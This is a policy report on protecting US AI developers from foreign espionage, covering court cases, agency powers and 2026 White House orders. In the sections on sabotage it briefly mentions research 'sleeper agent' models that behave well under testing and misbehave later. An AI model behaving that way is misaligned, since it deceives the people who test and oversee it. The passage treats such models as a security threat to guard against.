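# Who should protect AI technology and research from foreign theft: intelligence agencies, the defence department, regulators or developers

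## What is counterintelligence for AI, and why is it unclear who should do it?

Counterintelligence is the work of detecting, understanding and stopping the activities of foreign intelligence services and the people who act for them. Governments built it up to protect war plans, weapons designs and their own spies. In artificial intelligence (AI), most of what a foreign service would want to steal belongs to a handful of private developers, among them the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. These companies control the computers, the offices and the hiring, but the work also requires powers that only governments have, such as tapping a suspected spy's phone, expelling a diplomat or forbidding an export.

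*Executive Order 12333* (1981), which sets the rules for American intelligence agencies, defines counterintelligence broadly as gathering information and taking action to "identify, deceive, exploit, disrupt, or protect against" spying, sabotage and similar activities on behalf of foreign powers. Any company can do some of the protecting, for example by locking its doors, but deceiving and exploiting a foreign intelligence service, for example by turning one of its agents into a double agent, is work for a state.

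Cybersecurity overlaps with counterintelligence but starts with technical flaws rather than a foreign adversary. In *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026), the subcommittee's chairman describes the main civilian agency in the field, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which keeps a catalogue of software flaws that attackers already exploit. A flaw can be patched without knowing which country is behind an attack, whereas a counterintelligence officer starts by asking what a country's intelligence service wants, whom it has approached and what it will try next. Many of that service's methods involve no hacking. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, 20 specialists rated human spying and lapses by a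 company's own staff as highly feasible for attackers at every level of capability.

Police work, unlike counterintelligence, aims for a conviction. Baker (2018), a former general counsel of the FBI, points out in *Artificial Intelligence* that counterintelligence officers can succeed without anyone going to prison. They can have a diplomat expelled, supply evidence for sanctions, expose an operation publicly or quietly brief the person a foreign service is cultivating. They may prefer to wait, because acting too early can give away a source. Conversely, a court can decide a criminal case without anyone learning whether a foreign service was involved. In October 2026 prosecutors charged an OpenAI employee with hiding a recording device in a meeting room, and said they had no evidence that he acted for a foreign government. He has pleaded not guilty.

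Export control governs what an owner may sell or send abroad. It binds sellers who apply for licences, which spies don't do, but it constantly overlaps with counterintelligence. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes China's developers as working around American chip restrictions in three ways: finding computing power through smuggling, remote rental or domestic production; industrial espionage; and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another (CNAS, 2026). In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, testimony to the House Intelligence Committee in the summer of 2026, Feith concludes that export control and counterintelligence now run together and that the bureaucratic label matters less than the outcome. That seems right about the outcome, but it understates the importance of the label, which decides which official may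 ask a judge for a warrant and which may refuse a licence.

### What there is to take

Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told the Senate that models, algorithmic secrets, training datasets and AI hardware are at risk of theft. Unpublished research is also at risk.

The most complete form of AI theft is stealing a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has the file can run and adapt the model straight away, without further research.

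Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training or running models. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, stealing them gives a thief the capacity to build the next several models, whereas stealing weights only lets the thief use one. Better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so a stolen method can save years. It saves them only for someone who already has the chips, data and engineers to apply it, though a thief without those could sell it to someone who has them. Methods are also much harder to protect than weights, which can sit on a few guarded servers. A method may exist in code, a slide deck, a chat message and thirty people's heads, and some of the most valuable ones are short. Participants in the RAND study said that an idea like the transformer, the design behind today's language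 models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

A thief who steals training data avoids the work of collecting and cleaning it. Baker (2018), in the second part of *Artificial Intelligence*, put data near the top of the list because even unsophisticated algorithms can do well with enough of it, and suggested that this might explain China's interest in stolen records. Neither part of the essay has a separate entry for model weights, a sign of how the field has changed since then.

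Designs for chips and data centres matter because China's greatest shortage is computing power. Feith cites estimates that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, may produce only one or two per cent as much advanced AI computing capacity in 2026 as the United States. But stolen designs take time to exploit. Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official, said in Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) that someone who steals a chipmaker's secrets still has to find the means to build the hardware, whereas AI is code, which a rival can quickly put to new use.

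Unpublished research, including unreleased models, shows a rival where the field is going. Its value depends on how long others would take to find the same thing, which may be weeks or years. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece published before the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, warns that Chinese hackers could come to know more about these models than American officials do.

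### Theft, influence and sabotage

An engineer who copies training code to a private account and takes it to a company abroad has committed theft, but the owner still has the code and may not notice for months.

Foreign influence is an attempt by a foreign state to steer or corrupt a company, its staff, its data or its models, whether or not anything is stolen. According to Key4biz's *Le trappole sessuali nella Silicon Valley sono un problema anche per Google*, an Italian summary of a New York Times investigation, American investigators allege that a man arrested in the autumn of 2026 followed an employee of Palantir, a defence software company, on Russian instructions. The alleged aim was to intimidate staff over the company's support for Ukraine. *The Cold War has come to Silicon Valley* (Durns, 2026) describes the case mainly as information gathering, with attempts to photograph employees'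 screens in coffee shops. Both accounts may be true, since the same operation can intimidate staff and gather information from them.

Sabotage aims to break something. Feith gives the example of an attacker using compromised Chinese-made power equipment inside American data centres to shift huge electrical loads at once. He points to an accident in Northern Virginia on July 22, 2026, when a routine fault switched about 3,800 megawatts of data-centre demand from the grid to backup generators, and voltage and frequency swung as far away as Chicago. There was no blackout, but an attacker could learn from the accident.

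Some operations fall between sabotage and influence. Researchers have built "sleeper agent" models that behave well under testing and misbehave later, and The Cipher Brief's article counts this as sabotage. If a foreign state planted such behaviour in a model that otherwise worked perfectly, "influence" would be the better word. To defend against either, a developer has to check what comes in, including new recruits, suppliers' equipment and training data, whereas defending against theft means monitoring what leaves. The RAND study is detailed but deals almost entirely with theft.

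### Six functions, and who can perform them

Counterintelligence starts with collecting intelligence on foreign services: who their officers are, what they are after and whom they have recruited. Baker stresses that this collection has to be aggressive, to the point of recruiting sources inside the hostile service on foreign soil.

Somebody then has to warn the targets, whether that means one person or everyone. Mondaq's *FBI Warns Of Evolving Tactics In Trade Secret Theft And Economic Espionage* describes an FBI video about foreign officers who pose as online consulting firms, commission a harmless research paper and later ask for confidential material. Companies also warn their own staff. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* describes an OpenAI training scenario in which a spy posing as a friendly stranger keeps turning up with a child at a San Francisco playground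 and asking an employee about work.

Investigating means finding out whether a foreign intelligence service is behind a particular person or event. A developer can check its access logs and question its staff, but it cannot search anyone's home.

Setting security standards means deciding how well the technology should be guarded. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of security. The lowest two are ordinary good practice. The highest two involve shielded rooms, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel, and a company might need government help with some of these measures.

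A standard achieves little if a company can ignore it, so compelling compliance is a distinct function. There is disagreement over whether the United States should do more of this. According to a separate RAND report, competitive pressure gives reason to doubt voluntary commitments, but very strict rules could shut out small firms and hold back innovation.

The remaining task is coordination, which mostly means passing information from the body that has it to the one that can act on it. Agencies compete to be named the lead because a lead agency may direct the others, while a coordinating agency can only convene and advise them.

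Roughly, the powers fall out like this:

| Function | Intelligence agency | Police | Defence department | Regulator | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting intelligence on foreign services | Yes | Only through criminal cases | Yes, through its intelligence branches | No | No |
| Warning targets | Yes, if secrecy allows | Yes | Mainly its contractors | With what others pass on | Its own staff and peers |
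| Investigating | Yes, with tight limits at home | Yes | Its own staff and contractors | Breaches of its rules | Its own staff and systems |
| Setting security standards | Advice | Advice | For contractors | Yes, where a law allows | For itself and its suppliers |
| Compelling compliance | No | Only with criminal law | Through contracts | Yes | Through employment and supply contracts |
| Coordinating | Yes | On its cases | Within defence | Within its industry | Through industry groups |

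The FBI is both a police force and part of the intelligence community, and other countries divide these roles differently. But no single institution has all the information and powers needed to protect AI research. An intelligence agency may know that a foreign service is targeting a particular laboratory but have no power to make the laboratory change anything. A regulator could have that power but not know about the foreign service. The company can see a suspicious download and dismiss the employee responsible, but it has no way to find out who was paying him.

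### From government laboratories to commercial firms

These gaps existed during the Cold War too, but they mattered less because, as Feith says, much of the most sensitive technology was then in government laboratories, military sites, classified programmes and a fairly bounded set of defence contractors. The government owned the secret or was paying for it, so it could vet the staff, write security rules into the contract and call in its own counterintelligence officers without a private owner's permission. This made it clear who was responsible for protecting the secret, but it did not always keep the secret safe. Soviet spies still penetrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb.

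Baker anticipated this difficulty in August 2018, four years before ChatGPT. He called the protection of AI "a classic counterintelligence problem in a novel and high-stakes context" and said it had received little attention. He first suggested that officials draw up a "heat map" of the country's AI assets, showing which ones need protection, how vulnerable they are and where the gaps are. In the second part of the essay, he added that agencies would have to learn who was working on AI in the private sector. He expected this to be hard because companies would guard their data and intellectual property closely, which he thought was right.

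He also gave a reason for caution that still applies. Counterintelligence happens mostly at home, among the people it is supposed to protect, and its methods include wiretaps, covert searches and informants. He cited the FBI's investigation of Martin Luther King Jr. in the 1960s as an example of how these methods can be abused, and he considered the field's dense regulation necessary. Staff at a weapons laboratory accept some of this surveillance as a condition of the job, but most software engineers at commercial companies have not agreed to it.

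OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google employ large numbers of foreign nationals, Mint reports, and China supplies much of the top talent. Staff often move between rival firms and take what they know with them. The companies also sell the public access to their models, which lets outsiders distil them without breaking in. In response, the companies have started to build small security services of their own. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its own employees.

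The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees security at companies cleared for classified work, identified about 2,900 foreign attempts to obtain sensitive information or technology in fiscal year 2025, according to Key4biz, citing the New York Times. The figure covers only companies and universities with security clearances, so it leaves out any attempts against AI developers without them.

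Knowledge, like power, is divided between government and companies. CNAS (2025) calls the management of AI risk "a public problem in private hands" because a few companies hold most of the technical expertise but lack expertise in national security. Feith argues that Washington has no systematic way to notice when a firm crosses what he calls a "counterintelligence threshold", the point at which its technology becomes worth targeting by a foreign intelligence service. Too often, he says, officials find out because the firm wins a defence contract or suffers an intrusion. He wants the intelligence agencies to lead a formal effort to spot such firms early. The Cipher Brief's article instead proposes naming AI and advanced computing a critical infrastructure sector, with one federal agency assigned to support it. These proposals give different jobs to different kinds of agency, and neither covers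 all the work of protecting AI.

*Protecting American Investments in AI* (Drake, 2022) already described American counterintelligence as mostly reactive and short of resources, and called for a strategy and partnerships specific to AI. In July 2026, former officials made much the same request to the House Intelligence Committee. One of them, Frank Cilluffo, said that China's main intelligence service would now be looking at the companies that build frontier models. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (Defense One, 2026) reported that recent executive orders had assigned the FBI and the intelligence agencies to protect quantum computing research from foreign spies. For AI, the White House had told national security agencies to help but had not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework.

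## What has been stolen, and how good is the evidence?

The public evidence of AI theft comes from court cases, government agencies' counts, and officials and employees who talk to reporters. Court cases are the most reliable because prosecutors must produce proof that defence lawyers can challenge, but there are very few of them. Two prosecutions in San Francisco, one involving Google and one involving OpenAI, receive the most attention. So far, neither has established that a foreign government was involved.

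### Linwei Ding and Google's data centres

Google hired Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres, which gave him legitimate access to much of what he later took. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) dates the first copying to May 21, 2022, and describes periodic uploads until May 2, 2023. To avoid Google's logging of file transfers, Ding allegedly pasted material from confidential files into the note-taking app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those to a personal account. He copied more than 1,000 files this way.

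The stolen secrets concerned technology for training large models: Google's own AI chips, the systems that connect thousands of them, and the software that divides work among them. None of the seven categories of trade secret in the charges covers model weights.

Meanwhile Ding became involved with two companies in China without telling Google about either. In June 2022, according to the indictment, he received emails about a job as chief technology officer of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up, at about $14,800 a month. He spent the following winter in China and met investors on the company's behalf. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, to build software for managing large clusters of AI chips. That November he sent its members a document that mentioned Google's platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

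Google missed all of this for a year and a half. On December 2, 2023, Ding, who was in China, uploaded more files to a second personal account, and the company noticed. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work and did not intend to leave, and he signed a statement saying he had permanently deleted his copies. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing. Google did not learn until around December 29, after he had resigned, that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. The company then locked his laptop, checked his network history and found the earlier uploads. Camera footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at a Google entrance on three days when he was abroad. The FBI searched his home on January 6, 2024, the day before his flight.

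Ding's lawyer told the jury at the trial in January 2026 that his client had never used the files, passed them on or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). The jury still convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* described the theft as "for the benefit of the People's Republic of China".

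On August 20, 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven of Ding's espionage convictions and let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Economic espionage is a more serious charge than theft because prosecutors have to show that the thief intended or knew that the crime would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. They don't have to show that the government asked for anything. Ding had argued before trial that they did, but Chhabria rejected the argument, Courthouse News reported. Proving what Ding intended or knew is easier than proving a Chinese operation, but Chhabria still found that prosecutors had failed to do it. In June he had called the evidence that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan "overwhelming", but left the question about the Chinese government for later,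 according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

The ruling depended largely on when the evidence dated from. Prosecutors had a presentation in which Ding cited Chinese government policy on AI, a company memo about selling to government agencies and universities, and his application to a state-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China reach international standards in computing infrastructure. All three came from November and December 2023, but the court had to decide what he intended when he was copying the files, between May 2022 and April 2023. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria as saying the later evidence "merely suggested" that Ding had by then "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Chhabria also found no sign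 that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties.

The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* says that prosecutors usually prove this kind of intent with messages, payments or a documented relationship. In one such case, Mint reports, prosecutors said at trial that Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, had passed private information about critics of the Saudi government to Saudi Arabia in exchange for hundreds of thousands of dollars. He was convicted in 2022 and received 42 months in prison. Prosecutors produced no such link between Ding and Beijing.

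On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the judge exceeded the usual range of zero to six months because he thought it understated the seriousness of the theft. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. Ding must also pay a fine and Google's costs of a little over $189,000. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* reports a fine of $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports $2,500.

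Ding is appealing his theft conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*), and the Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts (Associated Press, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026).

On October 19, without waiting for the appeals, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on the start-up programme MiraclePlus and on three firms linked to it. The sanctions law covers companies that knowingly took part in or benefited from a significant theft of trade secrets, so the department did not have to show that a foreign government was behind the theft or persuade a jury. MiraclePlus says it never invested in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026), but the indictment describes a November 2023 agreement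 that gave a MiraclePlus affiliate seven per cent of Zhisuan in return for capital. China's commerce ministry said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

### The recorder at OpenAI

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI's security staff found a thumb-sized recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in a room that executives used for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026), prosecutors say that Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at the company, used AI chatbots to help him build the device, with prompts about speech-triggered recording and encrypting the memory card. OpenAI also used AI to identify him. Security footage shows him planting a recorder at the headquarters on October 5, according to KQED's *Federal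 Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026). The authorities arrested him on October 9.

Alfozan, a Saudi citizen, has pleaded not guilty to a single wiretapping charge, which alleges that he illegally used a device to intercept conversations. Prosecutors can win a conviction without showing why he wanted the recordings. They have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign state. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

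The question of a Saudi connection has come up mostly in arguments over bail, where the issue is whether the engineer would flee. On October 19, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered him held after prosecutors cited his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). A month later, his lawyer filed a motion saying prosecutors had admitted to finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the motion wrongly presumed their investigation was over, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026). On November 24, Tse granted him release on a $1 million bond. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* says Tse cited a lack of evidence of spying for the Saudi government.

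The next day prosecutors asked the court to send Alfozan back to jail, and a hearing was set for December 3. They argued that his ties to Saudi Arabia, including extensive communications with its officials, gave him a reason to leave, and Tse himself has referred to a "possibly limitless" offer of money from the Saudi government. These facts bear on whether Alfozan might flee, but they are much weaker evidence about the recorder. An agent of the Saudi government might well talk to its officials and receive its help after an arrest, but so might a well-connected engineer who, like Alfozan, has said he hopes to work in the Saudi technology industry one day.

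### What the counts include

Agency figures give a sense of scale but hardly any of the detail found in court cases, which cover only a few people. The best-known figure is the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's count of roughly 2,900 foreign attempts for fiscal year 2025. Companies with security clearances must report suspicious contacts to the agency, which then judges which ones look like the work of a foreign collector. These contacts can be as minor as an email asking for technical details or an odd job application, so the total measures attempts rather than thefts. It also depends on how carefully companies report, because a company that trains its staff to notice strange emails will report more incidents than one that doesn't.

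The count is a poor guide to how often foreign services approach AI developers. It leaves out developers without clearances, and even a developer that holds them may have most of its researchers working on commercial models, outside the cleared part of the business. The count also covers defence technology in general. A foreign service could therefore be approaching staff at every leading AI company without much effect on the total, and a rise in the total could come from shipbuilders or radar manufacturers.

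Estimates of Chinese theft have a similar problem. In GZERO Media's *Chinese national charged with stealing Google's trade secrets*, the analyst William Hannas says there are hundreds of known cases of outright theft benefiting China, and tens of thousands in which American technology reached China by unknown or obscured means. Both figures cover all technology, of which AI is a small part. The larger one indicates only how much technology has moved, since nobody knows how much of it was stolen.

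### What officials and employees tell reporters

Interviews can reveal recruitment attempts that never led to an arrest, so they are the main public source on recruitment, but they are hard to check. The Wall Street Journal's October 2026 report on the AI companies, which Mint republished, opens with the playground spy from OpenAI's training as though the meeting had really happened, and explains only afterwards that it is a scenario. The report's example of a sexual approach is also a story OpenAI tells its employees, about an American diplomat in Russia. Unnamed people familiar with the training describe the warnings, and there is little reason to doubt their accounts, but these show only that the companies are worried.

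Three outside experts in the same report have a commercial interest in the subject. Randy Watt, who says that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there", runs a firm that sells threat assessments. Aviv Nahum runs a start-up that detects insider risks, and Phil Venables, formerly Google Cloud's security chief, invests in that start-up. They may well be right, and their work teaches them things that outsiders don't know. But Watt gives no basis for his ratio, and the true number could be much lower or higher.

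The New York Times investigation of December 2026 rests partly on firmer evidence, the arrest in the Palantir case. A trial might settle whether the aim was to frighten staff or to gather information, because prosecutors would have to produce the alleged Russian instructions if they have them. The approaches that the investigation reconstructs from interviews alone will probably never be tested in court.

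Later accounts can also make a case sound stronger than it was. The Wall Street Journal report says a jury had convicted a former Google engineer of stealing the company's AI secrets and "giving the material to China". By then Chhabria had acquitted Ding of economic espionage, finding no indication that he intended to give the secrets to anyone in the Chinese government. The theft convictions are for taking the files to benefit himself and his company.

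### Model weights, influence and sabotage

There appears to be no publicly documented case of a foreign state stealing the weights of a leading AI model. This is only partly reassuring, because a state could run a stolen model in its own data centres without telling anyone. The White House has accused China of distilling American models on an industrial scale, but distillation needs only a model's outputs, so proving this would not show that anyone had taken the weights.

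The evidence of foreign influence consists of a few cases at the edges of the AI industry. Abouammo's is the best established. He sold information about people from Twitter, a social network, but the same method would work just as well against an AI developer, whose records of users' conversations may be even more revealing. The Palantir allegation is closer to actual influence, if the aim was intimidation. Neither case shows a foreign state changing what an AI model does.

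There is even less evidence of sabotage. The researchers' "sleeper agent" models and the Northern Virginia power accident are good reasons to look for weaknesses, but neither was the work of a foreign state. Poisoned training data would also be difficult to trace to its source, because developers collect much of their data from the public internet, where anyone can post a document under any name.

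### Why the public record is skewed

The court cases include only thieves who were caught, and they may not be typical. Ding copied files for almost a year without being caught. He came to Google's attention when he started uploading again from China, and the company uncovered the rest after he had presented his start-up to investors. If he had stopped in May 2023 and kept quiet about his new company, there might have been no case. A trained intelligence officer would presumably be more careful, so the public record may overrepresent amateurs and people acting for themselves.

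People also take files for reasons unrelated to foreign states. OpenAI and Apple have been in court over claims that departing employees took confidential files to their new jobs, Mint notes, and Elon Musk's company xAI has sued an engineer who moved to OpenAI on similar grounds. If American firms accuse each other's recruits of this, some foreign engineers who take files home will also be doing it for their careers. Access logs show the same activity whoever eventually benefits.

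Companies have good reasons to keep thefts quiet. A prosecution can be unpleasant for the victim. The Ding jury went through more than 100 Google documents about the company's AI supercomputers, and Google will recover only about $189,000. OpenAI and Anthropic each expect to seek valuations of more than a trillion dollars when they go public, and neither would want to tell investors that a rival may have its methods. OpenAI did announce that it had found the recorder, but the announcement also promoted how well its AI had helped find the culprit.

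Officials, on the other hand, have reasons to talk up the threat, since agencies that want money and authority to counter it benefit when it looks large. The week prosecutors unsealed the charge against Alfozan, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said the case showed why winning the "global super intelligence race" mattered to national security, although nobody had charged Alfozan with working for another country. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, called protecting AI secrets one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. The danger may still be real, but these incentives are a reason to give more weight to what officials can prove in court than to what they announce.

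Some of the missing evidence may be secret. When prosecutors first charged Ding in 2024, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group told GZERO Media that the FBI might know more about the case than it had revealed. This was reasonable, since agencies do withhold intelligence to protect their sources. But at trial two years later, the government offered no evidence connecting Ding's Chinese colleagues to the Chinese state, even though seven espionage counts depended on that connection.

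## Which US agencies are responsible now?

No US statute makes a single agency responsible for protecting AI companies from foreign spies. Several agencies each do part of the job under laws and orders that mostly predate the AI industry, and in 2026 President Trump assigned new tasks without deciding which agency leads.

### The standing division

The FBI has the strongest claim to responsibility inside the United States. Under Executive Order 12333, the FBI's director coordinates counterintelligence at home and the CIA's director coordinates it abroad. The order also keeps the CIA out of internal security. The FBI investigates the two crimes in the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, under which prosecutors charged Linwei Ding: theft of trade secrets, with a maximum of 10 years in prison, and economic espionage, with a maximum of 15. Agents need a judge's approval to search a suspect's home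 or listen to his calls, but not to visit a developer and explain how foreign intelligence services recruit engineers.

The FBI can't make the developer act on its advice, though. The company still decides whom to hire, where to keep the weights and how long to store access logs. The Act does give companies one incentive to protect their information, which counts as a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret. If a company let every contractor browse its training code, that code might not qualify. The FBI also has many other duties. H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that counterterrorism after September 11, 2001 had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese spies in American firms, Defense One reported.

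Under the Counterintelligence Enhancement Act of 2002, the director of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC) heads counterintelligence for the whole government. The centre, part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), writes the national counterintelligence strategy, ranks threats, helps to shape budgets and assesses the damage spies have done. It can also brief private companies and coordinate public warnings. But it cannot open an investigation, run an informant or order the FBI to do either, so a developer that reports a suspicious employee to the NCSC will end up talking to the FBI.

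The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War), intercepts foreign communications and oversees the security of the government's classified networks. Its interceptions could give the earliest sign that a foreign service is targeting a particular laboratory. The NSA can pass on a warning if secrecy allows, and it can help a company test and strengthen its systems if the company consents. It needs a court order to target the communications of an American company or anyone living in the United States, and it has no power to set security rules for commercial firms.

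The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), in the same department, does enforce rules, but only on companies with security clearances. These companies must report suspicious contacts and run a programme to detect staff who misuse their access. DCSA can inspect them, and a company that falls short risks losing its clearance. Most of these rules apply only to classified work, so they barely affect a developer's commercial researchers.

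CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, can order other civilian agencies to fix a software flaw, but it can offer private companies little more than advice, warnings and tools. It coordinates security across 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and AI is not one of them, although the information technology sector arguably includes the larger developers. CISA is also short of staff. According to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide by Horizon, which places technical specialists in federal offices, the agency was on its third acting director in June 2026 and had lost about a third of its staff in a year.

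At the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of sensitive technology, and its agents investigate unlicensed exports. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under voluntary agreements with the leading developers. The center may well know the developers' technical staff better than any counterintelligence agency does, but it has no authority to investigate spying. The *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill that the Senate Intelligence Committee reported on May 20, has a section on an intelligence community counterintelligence office at Commerce.

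The Energy Department has its own counterintelligence officers because it owns the nuclear weapons laboratories. According to Horizon, the supercomputers at the department's laboratories were the first to host frontier models in classified settings. If a developer installs a model at Los Alamos, the department's officers help guard that copy, but they have no authority over the copies on the developer's own servers.

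The Treasury chairs the committee that reviews foreign investment in American companies. These reviews matter because contracts can sometimes give an investor access to technology that a spy would have to steal. The Treasury can also freeze the American assets of people and firms under sanctions. It had little to do with AI policy until 2026. According to Horizon, that changed when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called in the heads of the largest banks the same day.

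### The June 2 order

Alarm about Mythos also explains much of the executive order Trump signed on June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). One of the order's aims is to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries", but nearly all its tasks concern how hackers might use AI, and hardly any deal with the threat of spies to AI companies.

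The order gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can join voluntarily. Members coordinate scans for software flaws, check that the flaws are real and decide which patches should go out first. This helps against a foreign service that breaks in through a flaw, but not against theft by an engineer who already has a password. A shared list of unpatched flaws would also be useful to a spy who stole it.

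The same order set up a voluntary system through which developers can show the government their most capable models before release. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, on conditions that cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, "insider-risk" and intellectual property. These conditions, which govern how the government handles the model, are the closest the order comes to counterintelligence. They are necessary because each new group with access gives a foreign intelligence service more people to try to recruit.

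The test also has the wrong threshold for preventing theft. A model could contain a training method that would save a rival years of work and still fall outside the system because the model is bad at hacking.

It is hard to judge from outside how the system works in practice. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the government was keeping its rulebook private, and that it met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House in early August to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models. But nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release.

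In line with its other instructions, the order tells the Attorney General to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under laws on identity fraud, hacking and wire fraud. It does not list the Economic Espionage Act among these laws. Prosecutors can still use that Act, but the order does not encourage them to.

### NSPM-11 and its "willing" companies

Three days later Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the document that comes closest to assigning the work. Most of it concerns how the armed forces and intelligence agencies should buy and use AI. It discusses protecting AI companies mainly in one paragraph, section 4(c).

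Under that paragraph, four officials had 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the country's most advanced AI. They are the secretaries of defence and energy, the DNI and the director of the NSA, who acts through the agency's AI Security Center. The partnerships may include:

- sharing intelligence about threats;
- staging joint mock attacks;
- helping to vet staff;
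- doing security research that companies could not undertake alone;
- strengthening the physical and digital security of data centres;
- giving the kind of technical support that defence contractors already receive.

The paragraph also covers distillation.

The list is sensible, and several items cover work that the RAND specialists said companies would need government help to do. But every item is optional for both sides. A developer can decline, and the agencies can help one company with vetting while giving another only a briefing. Careless developers may be the least willing to let officials look around, and thieves would presumably target them first.

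None of the four officials runs the FBI, CISA or the Commerce Department. The memorandum is addressed to the FBI's director and the Secretary of Homeland Security, who oversees CISA. It is not addressed to the Secretary of Commerce, who was an addressee of the memorandum it replaced, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The Commerce Department, which tests the developers' models and controls exports of their technology, therefore has no assigned part in protecting them.

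Leaving the FBI out does not reduce its powers, because NSPM-11 expressly preserves agencies' legal authority. But it does create a practical problem, for example in vetting staff. The Defense Department has plenty of experience with this, since DCSA carries out most federal background investigations. If a check turns up a payment from a foreign intelligence service, however, the FBI has to investigate it, and section 4(c) does not require anyone to involve the FBI at the start. It requires only that agencies "coordinate and deconflict" their dealings with companies "when practicable". To deconflict means to avoid interfering with each other's work, and "when practicable" lets each agency judge for itself whether it had time to check.

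NSPM-11 also omits an instruction from President Biden's 2024 memorandum, which told his national security staff and the DNI's office to review whether the government's intelligence priorities did enough to identify foreign intelligence threats to the American AI industry. The nearest instruction in NSPM-11 directs the DNI to give priority to collecting information on foreign AI technology. That is useful, but learning what Chinese developers have built is a different task from identifying Chinese intelligence officers' contacts in the American AI industry.

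The memorandum also gives some of the developers' new protectors a duty that could conflict with protecting them. Section 3(b) directs the Secretary of Defense and the DNI to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's AI policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to switch off or alter an AI system that the military depends on. The two officials may grant exceptions of up to a year for certain reasons, including sharing intelligence about threats. A developer in a quarrel with the Defense Department could therefore still receive warnings about spies, but only if the department makes an exception. The developer might also hesitate to tell the department about its security lapses when the department is already a dissatisfied customer.

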